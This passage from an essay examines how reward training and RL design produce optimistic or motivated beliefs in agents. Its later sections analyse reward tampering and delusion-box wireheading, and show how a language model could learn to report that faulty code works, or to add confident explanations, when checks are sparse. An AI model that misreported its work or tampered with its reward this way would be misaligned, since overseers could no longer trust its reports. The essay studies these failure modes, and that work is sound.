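This is an exponential tilt of whole histories. If each action can lead to only one next state, the tilt can only make some actions more probable than others, and it favours those that earn more. But if chance plays a part, p(τ) also contains the transition probabilities, and the tilt changes them too:

P(s′ | s, a, optimal) = P(s′ | s, a) × exp(V(s′)) / Σ P(s″ | s, a) × exp(V(s″))

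Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the log probability that everything from s′ onwards is optimal.

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1, or a lottery ticket that pays 3 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing. The ticket is worth 0.3 on average. Given optimality, though, the chance that it wins is

0.1 × e³ / (0.1 × e³ + 0.9 × e⁰) = 2.01/2.91 = 0.69

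The method assigns the ticket a value, often called its soft value, of log(2.91), or 1.07. The sure reward has a value of log(e¹), or 1, so the agent prefers the ticket.

If a judge passed each history with the stated probability, 69% of the tickets that passed would be winners, so the figure of 0.69 is correct for those tickets. It is a mistake to use it to predict whether someone who buys a ticket will win, because it is conditioned on an observation that nobody has made. By conditioning on that observation, the designer openly treats payoffs as if they were evidence, as Mayraz's optimists do.

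Larger rewards make the problem worse. If the ticket pays 30 and the sure reward is 10, the agent treats the ticket as practically certain to win. More data wouldn't help, because the method applies the tilt even when the agent knows the true odds exactly. Nobody intends this distortion, and it lasts as long as the agent uses the method.

Levine traces the problem to a hidden assumption that the agent can control the dynamics as well as its own actions, with only a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. An agent with that control would make bad outcomes less likely. The solution is to fix the transition probabilities and the starting state at their true values and let only the policy vary. The value of an action is then its reward plus the ordinary average of the value of what follows, so the ticket is worth 0.3 again.

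The repaired agent still buys the ticket 33% of the time, because the method also rewards variety in the agent's actions. With rewards ten times as large, it buys less than 0.1% of the time. Levine finds the repair slightly unsatisfying because the method is no longer a plain application of Bayes' rule. He shows, however, that the repaired method is a standard kind of approximate inference. The agent looks for the distribution closest to the tilted one, among distributions that don't change the dynamics.

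Another objection is that these calculations leave out the agent's ignorance. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* criticised Levine's framing in 2020. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a chain of states. At each state the agent can leave, or take a tiny penalty and move on. The last state holds a reward of either +1 or −1, with equal odds, and the agent can learn which only by going there.

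The last state's average reward is zero, so an agent that uses exponentiated rewards sees little difference between leaving and moving on, and does each half the time. Each state added to the chain roughly doubles the number of attempts it needs to reach the end. An agent that picks one of the two possibilities at random, and acts as if it were true for the whole attempt, needs two attempts on average. Tarbouriech and colleagues conclude that the "posteriors" in Levine's approach are unrelated to what the agent should believe about which actions are best. The tilt can therefore make an agent too optimistic about a lottery with known odds without giving it any reason to explore what it doesn't know.

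### Asking a model for a high score

Decision Transformer, a related method from 2021, chooses actions without estimating rewards or values. It learns from a fixed set of recorded histories to predict the next action from the current state and the return, which is the total reward the history went on to earn. To get good behaviour, the user enters a high return, and the program carries out the actions it predicts.

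*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this goes wrong. In its simplest example, one action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. A third is a gamble that never pays exactly 1. The recorded histories contain each action equally often. Of the histories that earned exactly 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the first gamble, so a program that has learned these proportions will take that gamble a third of the time when the user asks for 1. On average, it then earns 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or about −0.17.

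The selected histories contain only the gambles that succeeded, so anyone who looked only at them would conclude that gambles always succeed. Adding more records doesn't help, because the proportions in the records are already right.

Paster and colleagues prove that, given enough data, this kind of program can reliably reach a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. They fix the problem by sorting histories into groups that carry information about what the agent did but none about its luck. One network assigns the groups, and a second is trained to predict from them what the environment will do next. The first is trained to make those predictions fail. The program then learns to act on the average return of a history's group instead of the history's own return.

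The repair raised the average score (the best possible is 1) from −0.02 to 1.0 on the gambling problem, from 0.80 to 0.99 at Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048. Paster and colleagues point out that most standard tests for these programs involve little or no chance, which hides the fault.

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, found the same fault in a simulated driving task. A car follows another vehicle and earns reward for distance travelled, with a penalty of 100 for a crash. Half the time, the vehicle in front brakes hard at the last possible moment, and the car cannot tell in advance whether it will. When the researchers set Decision Transformer's target return to the highest in its data, the car crashed every time the other vehicle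 braked.

| How the program chose its actions | Average return | Trips without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, average return of the best recorded driver | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned return | 73.4 | 100% |
| Separate models of driver and traffic | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best recorded driver | 78.6 | 100% |

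Villaflor and colleagues developed the program with separate models. It generates several ways of driving and several ways the traffic might respond, then picks the way of driving with the best worst-case outcome. Its advantage was much smaller in a more realistic driving simulator, where it completed 96.3% of routes in an unfamiliar town. Decision Transformer completed 92.0% when given the highest target return and 96.0% when given a tuned one. A program that estimated values cautiously, without any of these models, completed 99.0%.

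It isn't obvious that Decision Transformer has a distorted belief, because it outputs actions, and we can't read a probability of braking from those. Villaflor and colleagues also discuss Trajectory Transformer, which does predict what the environment will do. Suppose one action gives a return of +10 or −10 with equal odds, and another gives 6 or 4. Trajectory Transformer can predict all four outcomes correctly and still choose the first action. The optimism comes from its search, which keeps the histories with the highest returns and so selects lucky outcomes along with good actions.

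### Copying what worked

Many people train programs, including language models, by collecting attempts, keeping the successful ones and imitating the actions in them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact imitation of successful attempts never lowers the success rate. So although this method also conditions on success, it doesn't produce the same recklessness, provided that "success" means what the designer wants.

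The new policy copies the actions from the successful attempts but doesn't change the environment. Those attempts included lucky breaks, which copying the actions can't reproduce. Russo warns against confusing the states that appear in successful attempts with those the new policy will reach.

When imitation fails, it is usually because it changes behavior very little. In Russo's example, a program chooses equally often between two options, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. After one round of imitation, it chooses the first option 49.5% of the time and the second 50.5% of the time, which raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

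This is compatible with the gambling result because the designer defines success differently in the two cases. Suppose again that the agent can buy the lottery ticket, and that the recorded agent bought it half the time. The designer can turn returns into successes faithfully by counting each history as a success with a probability proportional to its return. A winning ticket then always counts, a losing one never does, and the sure reward counts a third of the time. Tickets make up 23% of these successes. An agent that buys the ticket 23% of the time earns 0.84 on average, up from the recorded agent's 0.65.

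If the designer counts only returns above 1, every return that counts comes from a winning ticket, so the imitator always buys tickets and earns 0.3. In a simulation with 100 options, Russo found that raising the threshold helped at first, because it picked out the one option that was reliably good. Beyond a certain point, a higher threshold favoured options with poor averages and volatile results, and the policy became worse than the original.

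Even with a faithful definition, successful attempts are poor training data for a world model. In the example, every ticket among the successes is a winner, so a model trained only on them would estimate the chance of winning at 100%. A designer can safely discard the failures when training a system to imitate actions, but needs them when training it to predict what those actions lead to.

### Why ordinary learning ends up pessimistic

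Some researchers deliberately make a world model optimistic, to correct the excessive pessimism that arises when an agent gathers its own data. Suppose an agent can play two slot machines. It knows that machine A pays out 50% of the time. Machine B pays out 60% of the time, but the agent has won only four of its ten tries on it. Its best estimate for B is therefore 40%, so it plays A. As long as it keeps playing A, it gets no new data about B and can't correct its estimate.

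If B had instead won eight times out of ten, the agent would have overrated it, kept playing it and learned its true win rate. Agents therefore tend to correct their overestimates, but their underestimates can last forever. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) credits P. R. Kumar and A. Becker with identifying the general form of this problem in 1982.

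Suppose an agent always adopts the model that best fits its data and follows the best policy for that model. In the long run, its model becomes accurate about the actions it keeps taking, so the reward it expects matches the reward it gets. That reward can't be more than the best policy would earn, so the model predicts at most as much reward as the agent could really obtain, and often less. Each estimate is a fair reading of the data, but the error arises because the agent's goal affects which data it collects.

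Kumar and Becker's remedy was to favour models that promise more reward. The agent picks the model θ that maximises

log-likelihood of the data under θ + α(t) × J*(θ)

J*(θ) is the average reward that the best policy would earn if θ were true, and α(t) is the strength of the bias at time t. (Their original formula allows other increasing functions of J* in this place.)

With α at 10, the agent in the example raises its estimate for B from 0.4 to 0.63. This lowers the log-likelihood of the ten trials by 1.11, but it also raises the expected payoff of the best machine from 0.5 to 0.63, which adds 1.32 to the score. The agent therefore adopts the higher estimate and tries B again. If α were only 5, no higher estimate for B would add enough to the score to offset the loss in log-likelihood, and the agent would stay with A.

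The bias must therefore grow without limit, so that it eventually outweighs any unlucky run of early results. But it must grow more slowly than the number of observations, so that the bias per observation shrinks to zero. Suppose α is still 10 when the agent has tried B 1,000 times. If B won 400 times, raising its estimate above 0.5 would lower the log-likelihood by more than 20 and increase the bias term by at most 5, so the agent leaves the estimate at 0.4. If B won 600 times, the agent raises its estimate only to 0.602.

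Kumar and Becker showed that under these conditions the agent's average reward approaches the highest possible. The bias ensures that the final model predicts at least as much reward as the agent could obtain, and the data ensure that the agent gets the reward its model predicts. Both can be true only if the agent is following an optimal policy. The model may still be wrong about actions the agent has stopped taking.

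Mete and colleagues later studied how much reward the agent loses while it learns. They proved that if α grows logarithmically with time, the total loss grows at most logarithmically too. In their simulations, the method did better than two well-known alternatives. The proof requires setting the strength of the bias using the gap between the best and second-best policies, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment usually wouldn't know.

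The agent prefers a model partly because of the reward it predicts, so the agent's goal distorts its belief. But the distortion is intended and its effect fades. It is meant to make the agent collect data that will correct the belief. Another approach, upper confidence bounds, does this without distorting the estimate. A bandit player keeps an ordinary estimate and a margin of error for each machine and plays the one with the highest upper limit, so the optimism affects only the choice. Mete and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that the two approaches are closely related mathematically: one maximises reward within a limit on how badly the model may fit, and the other trades reward against fit.

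### Putting reward into a neural network's training

Until recently, researchers had used Kumar and Becker's method mainly on small problems, because finding the best policy for every possible model takes too much computation. The 2026 paper adapts it to neural networks that learn to play video games. The agent practises on events that its world model simulates. When an event turns out better than expected, the training procedure slightly raises the probability that the world model gives to it, and it lowers the probability of disappointing events. Policies usually learn this way, but here the procedure adjusts the probabilities of what the environment does as well as what the agent does.

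Mete and colleagues added this adjustment to DreamerV3, a leading agent of this kind, and tested it on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play per game. They scored each game so that random play counts as 0% and human play as 100%. The optimistic version averaged 152.68%, compared with 97.45% for the original DreamerV3.

The method helped less widely than that average suggests. Based on the scores for each game, Krull and Up N Down account for about 97% of the improvement. In Krull, the optimistic agent's mean score was twice the original's, but its median was lower (7,215 against 8,955), so a few exceptional runs must have raised the mean. The gain in Up N Down was more consistent, with the median rising from 14,185 to 51,325. The optimistic agent had the higher mean in 14 games and the lower mean in 11, with one tie. When Mete and colleagues made the same change to another agent, STORM,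 the average rose only from 75.90% to 80.68%.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that optimism helps when rewards are rare. In one task, the agent must swing a two-jointed arm upright and receives no reward until it succeeds. With optimism, the mean score rose from 8.4 to 34.6 and the median from 1.5 to 28. But if the model predicts no reward anywhere, this kind of optimism has no effect, because no imagined event turns out better than expected and there is nothing to amplify. That may be why neither version of DreamerV3 scored a point in Freeway.

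The method also includes a term that keeps the model's predictions varied, and performance fell without it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from more varied predictions rather than from optimism.

Mete and colleagues kept the bias at a constant 0.0001 per observation, although Kumar and Becker's theory requires it to fade. In the slot-machine example, a constant bias of that size would move an estimate of 0.6 by about 0.00002, and no amount of data would remove it. These figures don't carry over directly to a neural network, but there too the distortion is intended and small, and nothing in the method makes it temporary. Mete and colleagues acknowledge that a constant may be too simple, and they leave open whether their version has the guarantees of the original. They found that a bias of 0.1 badly damaged performance.

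### Training the model and the policy together

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, arrive at an optimistic model from a different complaint. Designers usually train a world model to be accurate and a policy to earn reward, and a more accurate model doesn't always lead to a better policy. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train both towards a single objective. The model that maximises it gives each history a probability proportional to

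p(τ) × R(τ)

where R(τ) is the total reward, which must be positive. So the model multiplies the true probability by the reward itself, where Levine's tutorial multiplies it by the exponential of the reward.

Suppose a ticket pays 3 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise returns its price of 1, so it is worth 1.2 on average. Under this objective, the best model has a winning probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 0.25, and an agent that believed this model would expect the ticket to pay 1.5 on average.

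Eysenbach and colleagues prevent this optimism by correcting the reward. The policy receives the log of the reward plus log(p/q), where p is the true probability of an event and q is the model's. A win is worth log 3 + log(0.1/0.25), and a loss is worth log 1 + log(0.9/0.75). Both equal log 1.2, or about 0.18, so the correction exactly cancels the optimism in this case. Over many steps, the corrected value is never higher than the log of the true expected return.

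The agent doesn't know p, so it trains a classifier to tell real events from imagined ones. The classifier's log-odds in effect measure how far the model departs from reality, and the agent uses them as the correction.

With an accurate classifier, the agent can use an optimistic model without overestimating how well it will do. In a simulated grid, random noise pushed the agent in every direction equally, but the learned model predicted that the noise would push it towards the goal. The agent with this model learned the task faster than one with the correct model. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute this to the optimism, which would make imagined attempts reach the goal more often and so give the policy more successes to learn from.

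They also tested whether an optimistic model is useful for other goals, since a distorted model should be a poor starting point for learning them. In the grid, the optimistic model sped up learning of difficult tasks similar to the original and didn't slow learning of dissimilar ones. But the grid is only one small environment, and the model distorted only the noise in it.

In the larger experiments with simulated robots, the correction discouraged exploration and hurt performance. Eysenbach and colleagues dropped it from the policy's reward and kept the optimistic model. The resulting agent roughly matched a leading method on three walking and running tasks and beat it on all four tasks with a robotic hand. However, its model made some unrealistic predictions. When a robot arm reached for a puck, the model predicted that the puck would slide towards the gripper before anything touched it.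 A running robot that tripped was more likely to stay upright in the model than in the simulator.

These simulators are deterministic, so in theory the best model would have matched them exactly. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that the networks were too limited to do this, which left some uncertainty, and the reward influenced how the model resolved it. Better data and larger networks should therefore reduce the distortion here. When the environment itself is random, the objective favours an optimistic model however much data the agent has, and only the correction guards against this.

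### Optimism without a motive

An agent can expect too much even if reward doesn't influence any of its estimates. Suppose ten slot machines each pay out half the time, and the agent's estimate for each one has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent will choose the machine with the highest estimate, which averages 0.65. With 100 machines, the highest estimate averages 0.75.

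The agent gets less reward than it expected, much as a wishful thinker would. Yet it would pass the fixed-evidence test from the first section, because its estimate for each machine would be the same whatever its goal. The goal determines only which estimate it acts on, and the highest estimate is usually too high by chance.

The error can build up because many learning programs value a state by its best-looking action and then use that value to assess earlier states. If an agent faces five choices in a row, each among ten equally good actions with errors like those above, it will overestimate its total reward by about 0.77.

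One remedy is for the agent to pick a machine using one set of trials and estimate its value using another. The second set didn't influence the choice, so its errors average out. Eysenbach and colleagues follow a common practice of keeping two value estimates and using the lower one, which tends to make the estimate too low instead of too high.

Bayes' rule with a correct prior also solves the problem. Suppose the machines' true chances vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. The highest of ten estimates then averages 0.72, while the true chance for that machine averages 0.61. An agent using Bayes' rule halves each estimate's distance from 0.5, which lowers the average for the highest estimate to the correct 0.61. If the agent knows that all the machines are the same, it ignores the differences between their estimates.

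A planner that searches through a learned model can make the same mistake on a larger scale. It compares many plans, and a plan can look good only because the model is wrong about it. Eysenbach and colleagues write that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model makes mistakes. They demonstrated this with a deliberately coarse model of a grid, which blurred the walls with the open squares beside them. Without the correction to its reward, the agent tried to walk through a wall and never reached the goal.

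On a task where a robot opens a drawer, an agent whose model was trained only for accuracy came to expect implausibly large rewards, while the agent with the optimistic model estimated its future rewards more accurately. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the first agent had learned to exploit errors in its model. So an agent that searches hard enough for high rewards in a model trained only for accuracy can become more overconfident than an agent with an optimistic model.

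An agent that can act in the world will often correct this unintended optimism. If it expects a shortcut through a wall, it goes there, hits the wall and records the result. This is why the errors that survive in the slot-machine problem with A and B tend to be pessimistic. An agent can therefore overestimate the plan it is about to try while underestimating plans it abandoned long ago.

An agent that must learn from a fixed set of records can't test optimistic beliefs in this way, so designers often make it pessimistic instead. In *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022), the agent keeps a range of possible models, weighted by how plausible they are. At each imagined step it draws several and uses one of the least favourable. Suppose half the plausible models predict that a bridge will hold and half predict that it will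 collapse. An agent that draws two and uses the worse one will plan as if the chance of collapse were 75%.

Guo and colleagues prove that this procedure is equivalent to planning with a reweighted belief, and that drawing more models while still using the worst makes the agent more pessimistic. Their method clearly beat the previous best in 9 of 18 standard tests and was competitive in the others. As with the worst-case beliefs in Hansen and Sargent's work, the pessimism is intended, and the agent's original belief remains available. The pessimism also depends on real uncertainty. If the records settle whether the bridge will hold, all the plausible models agree, so it makes no difference which one the agent uses.

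## Whether training on reward would produce motivated beliefs

An engineer could trace each distortion in the previous section to an equation or a method of choosing data. Training on reward might also distort beliefs without anyone designing it to. It strengthens the steps that led to good results and weakens those that led to bad ones. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which steps deserve the credit or blame. If some of those steps form beliefs, the reward could change what the agent believes.

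### The lion and the tax return

In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone who travels to lion country and gets mauled. The brain should weaken whatever produced that plan. But suppose the person's visual cortex recognises a lion, and the person panics and runs away. If the brain weakened whatever led to that unpleasant experience, it would learn not to recognise lions, and one would eventually eat the person. Alexander concludes that reward trains the brain regions that handle behaviour, but not those that handle perception.

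People take some actions to learn a fact, such as turning to see whether a yellowish blob is a lion. Most people would look, but people who fear that they are behind on their taxes may avoid opening their budgeting program while their finances get worse. Alexander speculates that unfamiliar tasks such as taxes and politics run partly on circuits that learn from reward. If these tasks ran entirely on such circuits, people could train themselves to believe that their taxes were done, no matter what letters they received. If only 5% ran on them, people could still learn not to check. In politics, these circuits could affect which sources people read and how far each unwelcome fact changes their minds.

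A simple learning program shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the program sees a lion and labels it "lion" with probability p. Standard reward training changes the log-odds of that label, on average, in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (reward after "lion" − reward after "no lion")

If training counts only the fright of recognising a lion, the reward might be −1 for recognising one and 0 for missing it, and the program gradually learns not to see lions. If training also counts a one-in-ten chance that an unnoticed lion does damage worth 100, the average reward for missing one is −10, and the program learns to see lions better. The fright is a form of belief utility, since it comes from believing a lion is there. A robot whose reward depended only on damage to its body would lose nothing by recognising a lion, so it would not learn a false belief in this way.

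### Readers' objections

In replies that Alexander published in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, several readers pointed out that reinforcement learning aims at total reward, so it should favour a small fright now over a mauling later. One suggested that learning depends on how soon the consequences arrive. Pain corrects a limp at once, and people learn from a bad trip within hours, but unpaid taxes may not cause trouble for years. The effects of a mistaken political opinion are so spread out that they may never correct it.

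Alexander responds with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but never sells. Seeing a green arrow feels good and seeing a red one feels bad, and misreading the arrow would have no bad consequences later. Yet the investor doesn't start seeing green arrows on red days. Alexander takes this as evidence that something protects perception from reward, but allows that reward may instead train vision only at the level of broad principles, in which case learning to misread the arrow would make the investor's sight worse everywhere else.

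A reader named Fox objects that reinforcement learning compares actions given the current situation. When a lion is present, running away is better than staying, so the method strengthens running without penalising recognition of the lion. An agent that can't observe its situation directly has to rely on its beliefs, and Fox notes that the theory then requires those beliefs to follow Bayes' rule. On this view, people leave tax letters unopened because they hate opening them, which affects what they learn but not how they interpret it. Fox also compares the brain to an organisation that can't always tell who caused a problem from who reported it, and argues that punishing messengers to some extent is reasonable until it can.

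Another reader, Gabriel, thinks the attention an idea gets depends on the probability that it is right multiplied by its value if right. An idea with a 10% chance of being worth 100 would then get more attention than one with a 90% chance of being worth 5. This resembles the cost-weighted estimates of the risk-sensitive controller. Distributing attention this way needn't involve a false belief, but it leads to one if the person mistakes how often an idea comes to mind for how likely it is.

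### Arguments that have to satisfy a planner

The post *Why Motivated Reasoning?* describes someone playing the computer game Civilization at 10 pm who knows it is time for bed but thinks that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't matter. According to the post, a short-sighted planner in the brain works as it always has, but it now has to satisfy a newer, long-range planner, so it tries out thoughts until one succeeds and the game continues. The post presents this as an alternative to the popular theory that motivated reasoning evolved because people argue more convincingly for what they believe; in this example, the player has no one else to convince.

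One commenter objects that gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket even though doing so brings no short-term reward, unless the belief itself feels good. Another suggests that the brain plans by inference, as in the method that Levine reviewed, but doesn't carefully separate what it controls from what it doesn't. Suppose staying up leaves the player tired 80% of the time, and being tired has a reward of -2. If the brain shifts that probability toward the better outcome, as if the player controlled it, the estimate falls to 35%. The player would then underestimate the risk of being tired even without a separate planner to deceive.

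A commenter who designs control systems argues that acting on the world always involves expecting success. A good temperature controller with enough heating power predicts that the room will reach its target, because if it predicted anything else, it would change the heating. But this prediction depends on the goal only because the controller acts to make it true. As another commenter replies, a controller that uses predictions to choose an action must predict what each action would do, and those predictions can't all match the target.

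### Learning from prediction on chosen data

*Valence & Beliefs*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, gives reward a less direct role. In Byrnes's account, the brain trains its world model by predicting what it will sense next and correcting the errors, so someone who hopes for a full wallet but finds it empty comes to believe it is empty. Reward trains decisions, including decisions about what to look at and think about, which determine what data the world model receives.

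Byrnes gives the example of someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent. This person can't simply decide to believe it, but can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top 50, and avoid thinking about how they found them. Their world model then learns the belief from those stories in the ordinary way. They have to avoid thinking about the search because someone who allowed for it could correct the bias, like the investors in the first section who remembered which reports they had thrown away.

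The same process affects what people work out for themselves. Byrnes uses "valence" for how good or bad a thought seems to the brain. Someone working out how to open a coconut finds the effort attractive because the thought of the open coconut has positive valence. When they look for reasons why their own design might fail, the thought of failure has negative valence and makes them want to stop. They therefore find more reasons to expect success than failure, even if they judge each reason fairly. Some organisations give the search for flaws to a separate "red team", whose members want to find them.

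### Rewarding an agent for its own estimates

A designer can also create the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent observes or believes. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine a "delusion box", a device between the world and an agent's sensors that the agent can program to replace its observations. They consider four idealised agents:

| What the agent seeks | What it does with the box |
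|---|---|
| Reward | Sets its reward signal to the maximum |
| A goal defined by its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge | Avoids relying on it, because it hides the world |

The reward-seeker uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If its average reward without the box is r, on a scale from 0 to 1, it starts using the box at the latest when it puts the probability that the box exists above 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds.

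None of these agents has to believe anything false, because an agent that remembers programming the box knows where its observations come from. The reward-seeker can keep receiving true information about everything except its reward, whereas the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to cut themselves off from true observations. The prediction-seeker also shows that rewarding an agent for accuracy can backfire if the agent can choose what to predict.

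*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a similar example in which an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. One remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base the reward on the agent's estimate of what is really there, so that an agent that knows it added the fake diamonds gains nothing from them.

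But the agent might then gain by changing the estimate. The paper finds that this depends on how the agent plans. If it judges every plan by its present world model and assumes it will keep acting on that model, it has no reason to tamper with its later models. An agent that expects to act on whatever model it has later may instead try to keep its present one, even if further training would improve it. Its goal would then make it resist changing its beliefs rather than make them too optimistic. These results assume that the reward function stays fixed and interprets the agent's estimates correctly.

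Training can change an agent's estimate even if the agent never plans to change it. Suppose a designer rewards a cleaning robot with its own estimated probability that the room is clean, and uses this reward to train the part that makes the estimate. Raising the estimate always raises the reward, so training pushes it up whether or not the room is clean. The designer can avoid this by training the estimator only on what the robot observes.

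### Why accuracy pays

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard points out that an agent with a false model has more immediate problems than tampering. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. If false beliefs cause failures like this, training on reward should remove them.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this claim. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. It succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. From its choices alone, an observer can then work out the probability P of any transition in the environment, with an error of at most

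√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses choices between incompatible goals. For example, an observer could let a robot choose between trying to make a machine start more than 60 times in 100 attempts and trying to make it start 60 times or fewer. The robot's choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely, and repeating the test with other numbers narrows down the probability it acts on.

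If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for an agent that can handle 51 steps and 0.03 for one that can handle 501. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the estimate from the 51-step agent could be zero or three times the true value. Agents that pursue only immediate results need no world model. In simulations, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

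The original theorem assumes the agent can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that can't. Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows what information an agent's behaviour contains, not what the agent knows or whether it uses that information to plan.

The theorem is relevant to wishful thinking because it involves a variety of goals. An agent that overestimates the chance that the machine will start does badly whenever its task is to bet against the machine, but an agent that always wants the machine to start may never be given such a task. Training on thousands of tasks should therefore correct most beliefs, but might not correct one that affects reward in the same direction in every task, such as the belief that the agent's own work is good enough.

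### Where the pressure is weak

Suppose a program has written some code, and the evidence gives a 40% chance that the code has a fault. The program earns 1 for reporting that the code works and 0.7 for reporting a possible fault. If it reports that the code works and a check finds a fault, it loses 5. If someone checks a share c of the reports, and checks always find faults, reporting that the code works earns on average

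1 − 0.4 × c × 5 = 1 − 2c

Training therefore favours the warning only if people check more than 15% of reports. If they check 10%, reporting that the code works earns 0.8, so training favours that report.

When the evidence is clearer, people can check fewer reports. If the chance of a fault is 90%, checking 7% of reports is enough to favour the warning. A smaller penalty for errors means more checking. If the program loses only 1 when a check finds a fault, people have to check more than 75% of reports. Training can also reward a justification for how it sounds. Suppose people usually check 20% of reports but only 10% of those with a confident explanation. The program then earns an average of 0.6 for saying that the code works, and 0.8 if it adds a confident explanation. It learns to add one, much as the short-sighted planner learns what satisfies the long-range one.

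Byrnes expects the same pattern in people. Few people fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. Self-deception about politics is more common because a mistaken opinion seldom has direct consequences for the person who holds it.

But the calculation concerns only what the program reports. A program that reported that the code worked, while still estimating a 40% chance that it did, would get just as much reward as one that believed its own report, and could use the estimate to decide what to test first. So if accuracy leads to more reward, we should expect the program's beliefs to be accurate, but its reports to be misleading where checks are weak.

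Training could still change what the program believes if the program uses the same internal machinery to estimate and to report. It could also change the belief if someone reads the program's reasoning and penalises reports that contradict it, because the program would avoid the penalty by reasoning its way to the convenient answer. Similarly, according to the popular evolutionary theory, people may persuade others more easily if they have first persuaded themselves.

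### Which parts of an agent the reward can change

Neural networks learn from gradients, which show how to change each weight to do better on some objective. A designer can block a gradient so that an objective has no effect on part of the network. If the reward objective can't change the world model, estimating is in a sense separate from acting, though without the guarantees of the separation principle.

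The Dreamer family of programs does this to varying degrees. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes DreamerV2, whose world model learns to predict images, rewards and the ends of games. The world model stays fixed while the policy learns from imagined experience, so the gradients that improve the policy and its value estimates don't affect the model's representations.

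DreamerV3 is less strictly separated. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested the program with the gradients from predicting rewards and values blocked, which implies that these gradients normally help shape its representations. Performance depended mostly on the gradients from reconstructing its observations.

However, training a model to predict reward is different from training it to obtain reward. When a model predicts too much reward, the gradient corrects the error. Like rational inattention, reward prediction can lead the model to represent a small but valuable object and ignore the scenery, without making it expect the object more often than it appears. But the optimistic version of DreamerV3 in the previous section does add a gradient that favours rewarding predictions.

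Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft entirely from recordings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train a large network to predict video. They then train it to imitate the recorded players and predict rewards as well, so gradients from these tasks also update the large network. In the last stage, when the program learns to maximise reward, they freeze that network and train only the small parts that output actions and values.

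They also prevent the model from directly using the program's current task to predict future video. Players looking for diamonds find more of them, so a model given the task might predict diamonds whatever the program did. Hafner and colleagues call this restriction crucial. They consider the freezing less important. Training the whole network brings small gains but takes more computation, and the prediction objectives must stay in place to preserve what the network has learned.

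Blocking gradients doesn't stop motivated beliefs from forming in the way Byrnes describes. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 collect their own data by acting, so the policy still affects what their world models learn about. Dreamer 4 learned from fixed recordings, so it couldn't choose its own data, but this also left it unable to investigate anything. Byrnes argues that to do innovative science, an AI must be able to direct its own thinking and choose what to learn, and that this ability brings some motivated reasoning with it.

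A language model has no such separation. Its policy and its world model are the same model, as Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts it, and the same weights predict text, produce reasoning and choose actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes more generally that a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world.

| System | Can the pursuit of reward change the world model's weights? | Does the policy affect the training data? |
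|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 | No | Yes |
| Dreamer 4 | No, in its standard form | No |
| Language model trained with reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |

When a language model's attempt at a task gets more reward than expected, typical reinforcement learning makes the words in that attempt more probable. Those words may include both a command that fixed a program and a sentence such as "this warning is probably harmless". Training treats the action and the statement of belief alike, so the credit-assignment problem in the lion example applies directly. Over many attempts, the changes roughly cancel out for a sentence that makes no difference to reward, but a sentence that tends to accompany higher reward becomes more common, whether or not it is true.

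Sharing weights may also protect a model's beliefs, as in Alexander's second explanation of the Bitcoin case. If the knowledge that identifies harmless warnings also helps with thousands of other tasks, distorting it would reduce reward on those tasks. Training could avoid this loss by distorting only the conclusions that affect approval and that people seldom check.

### What each side predicts

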